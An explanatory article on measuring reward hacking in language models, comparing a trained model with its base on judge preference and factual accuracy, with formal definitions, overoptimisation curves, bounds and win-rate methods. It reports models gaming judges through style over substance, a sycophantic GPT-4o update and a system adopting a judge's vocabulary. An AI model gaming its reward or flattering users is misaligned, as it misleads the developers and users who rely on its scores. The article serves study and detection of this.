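# Measuring reward hacking against a base model: judge preference and factual accuracy compared

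## How training against a judge can raise scores without raising quality

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a system's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A language model's score often comes from a judge, which may be a person or another language model, that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Developers train a model to score well with a judge, then often use a judge to compare the new version with the old one. If judges overrate long, tidy answers, the new version can win most of these comparisons while getting more facts wrong.

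Checking whether training has raised scores without raising quality in a given case involves two models, and most of the terms used to discuss this come from how developers build them.

### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the training process for non-specialists. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and the model learns general patterns and many facts. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers, until it responds to requests in the same way.

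In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developers score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result. Most requests have no such checker. Nobody can write a program to check whether an explanation of inflation is helpful, for example, so developers use a judge instead.

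### From a verdict to a reward

A judge's verdict usually has the form "A is better than B", but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Developers commonly get that number from a reward model, a language model with an extra output that assigns an answer a single score. They collect many verdicts and adjust the reward model until its scores reproduce them. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the judge prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher.

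*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company used a judge's verdicts to train a reward model for its reasoning model. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, one of the company's earlier models. It compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because judges tend to favour a position, and the company averaged the four verdicts. The company kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs for training the reward model.

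The reward model then scores the answers in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI's procedure samples 16 answers to each question, scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. Answers that score above the average become more probable. The update uses only these scores, apart from some terms that limit how far the model can move. So if four answers have headings and outscore the twelve without, headings become more probable, whether or not the facts under them are correct.

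### Which model is the base

"Base model" has at least three meanings in this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for the product of pre-training. Papers on reinforcement learning often use it for the instruction-tuned model with which the experiment starts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) contains both uses. Its theory refers to a "base policy", "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model that produces the answers. In the experiments, this base policy is an instruction-tuned version of the open model Qwen3, while the reward models are built from "Qwen3 base models". A table by DeepSeek-AI has a "Base Model" column that lists purely pretrained models alongside one with "Instruct" in its name.

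The base can also be a model that has already had a good deal of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's last training stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the judge-derived reward only in the final 400. Measuring that reward's effect on the model would require using the checkpoint from step 1,300 as the base.

From here on, *base model* means the model as it stood before the training under examination, and *trained model* means the same model afterwards. Many training procedures penalise the model for straying from a "reference model", which may not be the base model. DeepSeek-AI, for example, replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Comparing the trained model with that reference would show only how much it had changed since the last replacement, not since the start of training.

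### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks what year a telegraph cable first carried a message across the Atlantic. The base model answers 1858 and adds that this cable failed within weeks and that a lasting one followed in 1866. The trained model writes about 200 words under three headings, covering the background, the laying of the cable and its importance for trade. It mentions the financier Cyrus Field and the ship *Great Eastern*, but it gives the wrong year, 1866.

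The right year is 1858. The judge prefers the trained model's answer.

The verdict is understandable, because the longer answer is better organised, gives more context, and gets nearly everything right. The two answers contradict each other on the year, but a judge without the correct date has no particular reason to side with the shorter one. This error is common enough for benchmark designers to have named it. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models, includes a test set of 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers. One of its five categories is "Style-Over-Substance", which covers polished writing that hides factual or logical flaws. Human raters can make the same error. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert attributes this to average users finding longer answers more thorough, helpful and trustworthy.

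If the trained model had written the same 200 words under the same headings but given the year as 1858, the judge would presumably have preferred that answer too. Training would then have improved the answer, or at worst padded it, but the judge's verdict would be the same as in the original example, where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Using many questions instead of one doesn't solve this problem. Results are usually summarized as a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the base model's. If the two models were equally matched, the win rate would be about 50%. With a win rate of 70%, the winning answers could all be like the one with 1858 in it, or mostly like the one with 1866, and you can't tell which from the win rate alone.

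### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

The score that training raises is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the designers want and usually cannot measure directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, say that a reward is misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of answers. The telegraph question is a small instance, at least for a user who wanted the year: the true reward puts the short answer first, and the proxy puts it second. (The formal definitions of reward hacking build on this idea of two orderings, and they differ in what they compare with what.)

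Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so reversals that were only occasional beforehand can do more harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording, which Lambert traces to Keith Hoskin in 1996, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in language models. Early in training, high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data behind the judge's scores, and the scores for those answers depend mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality.

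This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here, as Lambert points out, the model really does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old ones. Testing on fresh examples therefore doesn't reveal the problem, which lies in the measure itself.

In one well-known case, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it to the old one. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but no evaluation tracked whether it validated users too readily.

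### The curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised an instruction-tuned model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

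They plotted the two scores against the distance from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers and is zero when they are identical. The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, flattened out and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold reward set to zero, this formula fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning:

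R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. β shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger, so the gold score peaks later for larger models. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the formula falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond that point, the trained model scores worse on the gold measure than the model it started from. Its proxy reward is the highest it has ever been, and someone who watched only the proxy would not have noticed when the gold score peaked.

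Two things contribute to the gap between the curves. The first is random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, picking answers with high proxy scores partly means picking answers whose scores are too high by chance. When the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of the proxy's gain is real. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the proxy's failure on answers unlike those it was trained to score. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after extra length stops improving the answer. A measurement should therefore distinguish a proxy gain that is only partly real from a loss of quality, which is the stronger finding.

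Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They had no gold reward, so they used the win rate according to GPT-4, which is itself the kind of judge in question here. In an analysis of how far one can safely train with a given amount of data, Aouad and colleagues found that the attainable gain over the starting model grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the starting model adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Because logarithms grow slowly, doubling the data raises this limit only slightly.

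DeepSeek-AI reported a fall of the same kind in a production setting. When it trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down, and it kept the judge-derived reward to those last 400 steps for that reason. Codeforces tests programming, so this says nothing direct about factual accuracy. It does have one advantage over the gold reward of 2022, which was only another reward model: a program either passes its tests or it doesn't. Gao and colleagues were open about the limitation. Their setup cannot register a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right. (Whether any judge can fill the role of the gold reward is a large question in its own right.)

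### Two measurements, on both models

For questions like the one about the telegraph, evaluators can look up the year, which is more reliable than asking a second judge, but it matters which answers they check.

Suppose that on 1,000 factual questions the judge prefers the trained model's answer 700 times, and the trained model gets 600 answers right. If the base model got 500 right, accuracy rose along with the judge's preference. If the base model got 700 right, training led to 100 fewer correct answers, yet the judge still scored the result as a clear improvement. The trained model's figures are the same in both cases, so the base model's accuracy is needed to tell them apart.

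The same applies to single errors. Had the base model also answered 1866, the trained model would have inherited the mistake, and its win would be evidence of the effect of headings but not of lost accuracy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, build this comparison with the base model into their experiments. They train a model with a judge's verdict as its only reward and check correctness with a program that has no influence on training. They count as hacking only the rise in wrong-but-accepted answers since step 0, which excludes errors the judge was already making.

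Comparing accuracy alone isn't enough either. A model can lose facts in training for reasons unrelated to pleasing the judge, and the judge may well lower its score for that. The suspicious pattern is a judge's score that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, and detecting it requires both measurements on both models. It also requires a fair number of questions, because language models choose their answers partly at random, and the base model might also have said 1866 if asked again.

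## Definitions of reward hacking that compare a trained model with its base

If training stops just past the peak of the gold-reward curve that Gao and colleagues measured, the finished model is better than the base model but worse than an earlier checkpoint. Published definitions of reward hacking differ on what to compare the finished model with, so they can disagree about whether this case qualifies.

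### Falling below the base model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built their definition around the base model. It begins by settling which rewards deserve the name of proxy. Take the answers that the base model gives, score each one with the candidate proxy and with the true reward, and compute the correlation r between the two sets of scores. If r is above zero, the candidate is an *r-correlated proxy*. A model optimised for such a proxy is then reward hacking if it earns less true reward on average than the base model does. With J(π, R) for the average true reward R of a policy π, the condition is

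J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

If the policy that maximises the proxy meets this condition, the proxy itself is *hackable*.

The correlation requirement excludes cases where the training reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the true reward. For example, if a developer flipped a sign by mistake and trained a model on the negative of the true reward, true reward would go down, but nobody would call this reward hacking.

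Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation on the base model's behaviour rather than on all possible behaviour because, they argue, designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A self-driving car trained on average speed learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. With nobody merging, highway traffic sped up enough to raise the average speed, while the commutes of everyone stuck behind the stopped car grew without limit. Human drivers almost never block the ramp this way, so the correlation found in their driving didn't cover it.

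The same reasoning applies to reward models trained on a judge's verdicts. The judged answers usually come from the model that developers are about to train, so the reward model should be most accurate on those answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove, for example, that r is at least 0.8 if the reward model's mean squared error on those answers is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward.

The base model's true reward also serves as the threshold for reward hacking. Requiring a trained model to match the best possible policy would be too demanding, because a model can be mediocre without having hacked its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses that test for a different purpose, calling a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than an optimal policy would. Most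 proxies would fail this test, and nobody knows what an optimal policy would score for a language model. Developers can at least try to measure the base model's true reward, and if the trained model falls below it, they would have been better off not training the model further.

### Hackability as a relation between two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had asked an earlier question: could optimising a given proxy ever make things worse? Their definition concerns two reward functions and a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable relative to that set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

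J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, there is at least one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The definition doesn't require any training or treat either policy as the base.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, which earns 1 point of true reward, above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because ignoring the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses a ranking.

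Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all policies that may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help. This result is probably the relevant one for language models, because training adjusts their probabilities by small amounts in many directions. However, a real training run reaches far fewer policies than the theorem covers.

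By this standard nearly every judge is hackable, so the label does little to distinguish bad judges from good ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats both kinds of reversal alike, including policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would hardly ever find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. As one remedy, they suggest counting a reversal only if the true rewards differ by more than some margin.

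Another way to make the definition less strict is to shrink the set of policies to two, the base model and the trained model. If the trained model has the higher proxy reward, the rewards are then hackable exactly when its true reward is lower than the base model's. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same threshold but add a correlation requirement. When the proxy and the true reward both distinguish the two policies, they must rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues overlooked this in a theorem about finite sets with at least two policies that behave differently. It stated that every such set has an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies but does not rank them all as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies, plotted by how often they take each action in each situation,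 do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem does not cover the two-model case.

### Comparing checkpoints, and measuring the gap

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares each stage of training with the one before it. The warning sign is a step where the proxy reward rises while independently measured quality falls. This comparison can reveal a decline long before the model falls below its base, but it is more exposed to noise because the difference between neighbouring checkpoints may be smaller than the measurement error.

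Wahi doesn't offer this signal as a full definition, because a model may exploit the judge from the beginning or raise its score while quality stays the same. In a case from Wahi's earlier work, changing a system's prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for its rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects hadn't changed, so a test that requires quality to fall would have missed this.

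The *signed gap* covers such cases. It is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward:

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Here Ĵ is the average proxy reward and J the average true reward of the same policy. The gap makes sense only if both rewards are on a common scale, and a judge's preferences and a count of correct answers don't naturally share one. Even on a common scale, a positive gap can be harmless. If a judge scores every answer 10 points too high, the gap is 10 for every model, but the judge still ranks them all correctly. Wahi therefore also uses g(π) − g(π₀), the trained model's gap minus the base model's. This removes any constant error and leaves the disagreement that arose during training. Wahi recommends reporting the two rewards separately as well, because a difference of 10 could come from a proxy gain of 20 and a true gain of 10, or from no proxy gain and a true loss of 10.

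### Four models trained from one base

In an invented example, a base model scores 50 out of 100 on both the proxy and the true reward. Developers train four models from it, and each reaches 70 on the proxy. On the base model's answers, r is above zero, and the proxy rises at every step of training. In three runs, the true reward moves steadily to its final value. In the fourth, it climbs to 60 and then falls to 55.

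| Final true reward | Final proxy reward | Below the base model? | True reward fell while proxy rose? | g(π) − g(π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | No | No | 10 |
| 50 | 70 | No | No | 20 |
| 45 | 70 | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| 55, after a peak of 60 | 70 | No | Yes | 15 |

Only the model that ended at 45 is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The step-by-step signal also flags the model that ended at 55, which is useful to a developer because the checkpoint at 60 was the better one to keep. Comparing the finished model with its base would have shown a five-point gain and given the developer no reason to look for that checkpoint.

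The model that ended at 50 passes both tests, and because it has lost nothing, it is reasonable not to call it hacked. But none of its 20-point proxy gain is real, so anyone who relied on the judge would wrongly conclude that the model had improved, and only the gap shows this.

The gap is also positive for the model that ended at 60, which improved by every measure. Random error in the judge alone can produce this result. A positive gap therefore measures how much of the judge's gain lacks support, but doesn't by itself show hacking. Wahi sets no threshold above which it would.

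Hackability differs in that it concerns what the proxy could lead to, whichever model a developer has. Relative to a set containing the base and all four trained models, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because they rank the base and the model that ended at 45 in opposite orders. This holds even for a developer whose own run produced the model that ended at 60.

The base model's gap is zero in this example, so subtracting it changes nothing. If the judge had scored every answer 10 points too high, the four gaps would be 20, 30, 35 and 25, and subtracting the base model's gap of 10 would give the figures in the table.

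### What the correlation requirement lets in and keeps out

The table is based on an assumed correlation, which can be checked with a small calculation by Wahi that involves no language model. A base policy chooses among five outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the base policy's average true reward is 0.31.

One proxy scores the five outputs 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. These scores are close to the true rewards for the three common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. The base policy produces the rare outputs only 4% of the time, so the correlation between proxy and true reward on its behaviour still works out at 0.93. Almost any designer would be happy with that, but the policy that maximises the proxy always gives the fifth output and earns a true reward of 0.1, so the proxy is hackable.

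Wahi optimises this proxy in several ways. When the policy can shift probability freely among the outputs, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried, which is still above the base, as with the model that ended at 55. Under best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, true reward rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows, well below the base. So even with the same proxy and base, whether the result counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on the method and on how strongly the proxy is optimised.

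Another proxy in the same calculation gives a score of 0.90 to the worthless output that the base produces half the time. Under one form of optimisation, true reward falls to 0.04 while proxy reward reaches 0.87. The two rewards have a correlation of −0.43 on the base policy's behaviour, so the second isn't a proxy in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their definition therefore doesn't count the collapse as reward hacking, though it looks like a plain case. That result is defensible, because comparing scores with true quality on a sample of the base model's answers would have revealed the judge's fault before training began. The step-by-step signal has no correlation requirement and would register the fall.

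The baseline-subtracted gap separates the judge's error on the base policy from the error added by optimisation. The base policy's proxy reward is 0.75, which is already 0.44 too high. After optimisation the gap is 0.83, so slightly more than half of the final error was there from the start.

### How much of a proxy gain has to be real

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain that depends on the proxy gain, the correlation and the distance between the two models.

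Put both rewards on a standard scale by subtracting the base model's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores that its answers receive. Write P for an answer's standardised proxy reward and T for its standardised true reward. On the base model's answers, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. One can therefore write

P = rT + √(1 − r²) E

The remainder E also has mean 0 and variance 1 on those answers and is uncorrelated with T. It represents everything that affects the judge's score independently of true quality, such as headings.

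Now take averages over the trained model's answers instead. With both gains in standard deviations, this gives

proxy gain = r × true gain + √(1 − r²) × (average of E)

Nobody can observe the average of E. It was zero for the base model, though, and it can move away from zero only as far as training has changed the probabilities of the answers. Let p be the probability of a given prompt and answer under the base model, and q its probability under the trained model. Then

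average of E = Σ (q − p) E = Σ (√p E) × ((q − p)/√p)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is never larger than the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. One of those sums, Σ p E², is the variance of E on the base model's answers, which is 1. The other, Σ (q − p)²/p, is the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence), a measure of how far apart the two models are. So the average of E is at most √χ². Putting this into the equation for the proxy gain and solving for the true gain gives

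true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

This is the same bound as in the paper's theorem, whose proof applies the inequality directly to P − rT. It requires that the trained model never give an answer that had zero probability under the base model. Language models normally meet this condition because, as Wahi notes, they give every permitted text a nonzero probability.

When r = 0.6 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 puts the floor on the change in true reward at (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or +0.33, so true reward must have gone up. A χ² of 4 lowers the floor to (1 − 1.6)/0.6, or −1.0, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement. The trained model's answers are on average twice as probable under the trained model as under the base model when χ² is 1, and five times as probable when χ² is 4.

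The example with χ² = 1 is a best case, because its proxy gain of 1 is the largest that this distance allows. A lemma in the paper implies that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². A model reaches this maximum only by changing each answer's probability in proportion to its standardised proxy score. The true gain is then exactly r, or 0.6, so the floor of 0.33 holds but is well below the actual value.

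Training soon moves a language model too far from its base for the floor to be useful. The χ² divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 5 implies a χ² of at least 147. The proxy gain would then have to exceed 9.7 standard deviations for the floor to be above zero if r = 0.6, and 5.3 even if r = 0.9. If a judge scores from 1 to 10 and its scores for the base model have a standard deviation of 2, the largest gain it can record is 4.5 standard deviations. The theorem therefore explains why it helps to stay near the base model, but it will rarely prove that a heavily trained model has improved.

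Wahi gives a similar limit on how much the gap can change: |g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of the judge's error. This limit is tighter for small changes. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to change by at most 0.2. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the limit is at least M, which the change can never exceed anyway.

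A policy's KL divergence from its base limits how much reward hacking is possible but doesn't measure how much has occurred. In another of Wahi's small examples, three outputs are equally likely and the judge overrates one of them, so the base policy's gap is 0.33. One policy has shifted away from the overrated output, which lowers its gap to 0.15 even though its KL divergence is 0.28. Another has shifted towards that output and has a gap of 0.40, with a KL divergence of just 0.013.

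The value of r also needs careful interpretation because it pools answers to different questions. Suppose a judge gives high marks on easy questions, which the base model usually gets right, and low marks on hard ones. Then r can be well above zero even if the judge can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Training changes only the answers, so this part of the correlation doesn't guide it toward more accurate ones. To measure how much of r comes from differences between questions, one can sample several answers to each question and compute the correlation within questions.

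The floor has a further limitation. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy beats the base on both rewards, yet the floor is at or below zero for every policy. A floor at or below zero is therefore not evidence that the model got worse.

### Experiments with a χ² penalty

The theorem suggests training a model to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models more often penalise the KL divergence. The χ² penalty grows much faster for answers that the base model would hardly ever give, which are the answers a judge scores least reliably.

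Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin treatment simulator, a small grid world with tomatoes to water, and a language model. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered true reward below the base model's in all five. In the insulin simulator, where the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, true reward fell from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). With the best χ² penalty, it was −47.6. In traffic control, the corresponding figures were −2.28 for the base, −57.38 without a penalty and −1.15 with one.

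Those two results depend on penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal, and still cause dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but they can differ for an agent that works through many steps.

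The small language-model experiment started from an instruction-tuned base model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter network, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, much as in earlier work by Gao and colleagues. The base model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These figures are medians over five runs.

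The χ² penalty's main advantage was that it was easier to tune. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine strengths of each penalty, and the median model beat the base at five strengths of the χ² penalty but only two of the KL penalty. They also had GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compare the trained models with the base. The median win rates were 52.8% with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty, a small difference. But the five χ² runs all had win rates between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one of the five KL runs had a win rate of 11.9%.

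Two things weaken these results as a guide to practice. The reported scores are for whichever strength did best on the true reward, and a developer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose that way. Also, the "true" reward in the language-model experiment was itself a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on the true reward in the other settings but not in this one, because they found that the learned model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

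*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the earlier definition of a proxy but replaces the penalty. It considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. The designer must choose r, and the protection holds only if the true reward is among the rewards considered.

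## Choosing the base model and measuring the judge's preference over it

Each of these tests starts from a base model, and a developer usually has several earlier models to choose from. In an invented example, a developer pretrains a model, instruction-tunes it and then trains it against a judge for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint at step 1,000. The judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the finished model scores 2.9.

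| Finished model compared with | That model's score | Finished model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.0 | 95% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.0 | 71% |
| Checkpoint at step 1,000 | 2.6 | 57% |
| Another company's model | 3.5 | 35% |

The judge and the finished model are the same in every row, so the choice of opponent alone moves the win rate from 35% to 95%.

### What each comparison credits to training

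A pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it, so the judge will prefer almost any orderly reply. The 95% therefore mostly reflects instruction tuning. If instruction tuning taught the model to use headings and lists, the gain also includes the judge's preference for them, even though the later training didn't produce them.

The checkpoint at step 1,000 has the opposite fault, because comparing against it hides exploits the model learned earlier. Suppose the model learned in its first 500 steps to use headings because the judge prefers them. The checkpoint uses headings too, so they give neither model an advantage, and the 57% leaves out an exploit that the judge's reward produced. A late checkpoint is the right base only for measuring the effect of the steps after it, such as the 400 steps in which DeepSeek-AI used its judge-derived reward.

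The base for the whole run is the instruction-tuned model. More generally, it should be the last version that the judge had not influenced. If the developer had used the same judge to select the instruction-tuning examples, the judge would already have influenced this model to some extent. The 71% also reflects everything else that happened in the run. For example, if the developer combined the judge's reward with reward from a checker for maths problems, a second run from the same base without the judge's reward would help to separate their effects.

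Public leaderboards often use an unrelated model as a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval compared every model with GPT-4 Turbo on the same 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). This is convenient for ranking models from different companies, but the 35% in the table doesn't measure the effect of training, because the comparison leaves out the earlier, instruction-tuned model. The developer would also have to run that model against GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate would be 18%, and the rise from 18% to 35% would reflect the training.

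Even then, a direct comparison is usually better, because an outside opponent may be so strong that changes to a model barely affect its win rate. Alpaca-7B, a small early model, won 2.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and an instruction to answer in as much detail as possible raised this to only 2.9%. The same instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 64.3%.

The base model also has to run in the same setup as the trained one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims and reported 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model. But the trained model ran with a monitor that flagged doubtful claims and a procedure that picked the best of 32 corrections, while the original ran without either. In the paper's breakdown, only 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the model becoming less prone to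 hallucinate. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when it ran with the monitor and had corrections inserted into its text.

### Collecting the verdicts

Both models answer the same prompts, preferably ones that training didn't use. They also need the same sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words and how long it may continue. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, gives every model a limit of 4,096 tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. (A token is a word or part of a word. Lower values of temperature and top-p make the choice of words less random.)

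The instructions that accompany each prompt must match too. One added sentence, without any training, raised the win rate from 50% to 64.3%. When Dubois and colleagues instead told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%.

The judge then sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. In the protocol of *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), the judge chooses A, B or a tie each time, and the evaluator maps the choice back to the model that wrote the answer. How much the order matters varies by judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight judges in two conditions. Only GPT-5.4 had no detectable position bias in either condition. Most of the others leaned towards the second answer, while Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first.

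AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which cancels any bias towards one position on average and needs half as many judgements. Running both orders also shows how many verdicts change with the order. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs. But the better answer's win rate was just 7 points higher when it came first, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. The test used only ten reference answers per language, so these rates are rough.

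The evaluator needs to decide in advance how to count ties. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 550 wins, 200 ties and 250 losses. The win rate is 55% if only outright wins count, 69% if the evaluator drops the ties, and 65% if each tie counts as half a win. Counting ties as half a win keeps two equally matched models at 50%, and it also works for pairs where the judge picks a different model after the order of the responses is swapped.

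### How precise the win rate is

If each of n prompts yields one win or loss, the standard error of a win rate w is √(w(1 − w)/n). For a win rate of 64% on 1,000 prompts, it is 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 67%. With ties and double verdicts, each prompt has a score between 0 and 1, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by √n.

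The judge might have reached a different verdict on another pair of answers to the same prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt from each model averages out this noise, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. If each source accounts for half of the variance, four pairs per prompt would cut the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points, and more samples could not bring it below 1.1. Treating the 4,000 verdicts as independent would understate it as 0.8. An evaluator who can run 4,000 comparisons gets a more precise win rate by using 4,000 different prompts, but only repeated samples show whether the verdict on a particular prompt is stable.

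The interval doesn't account for errors that the judge makes consistently, and it applies to one trained model, not to the training method. Repeating the training can change the result far more than drawing new prompts, as it did for Laidlaw and colleagues when one of their runs with a KL penalty ended far below the median.

### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

A judge can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 10. The judge gain is then the trained model's average score minus the base model's. If the judge instead picks the better of the two answers, the gain is the win rate minus 50%, so a win rate of 64% is a gain of 14 percentage points. A small gain in score can correspond to a large gain in win rate. If the trained model scored 7.1 and the base model 7.0 on every prompt, the gain in score would be only 0.1, but a judge that always picked the higher-scoring answer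 would give the trained model a win rate of 100%. The two gains can also have opposite signs. If the trained model scores 9 against the base model's 5 on 40% of prompts, and 6 against 7 on the rest, its average score is one point higher but its win rate is 40%.

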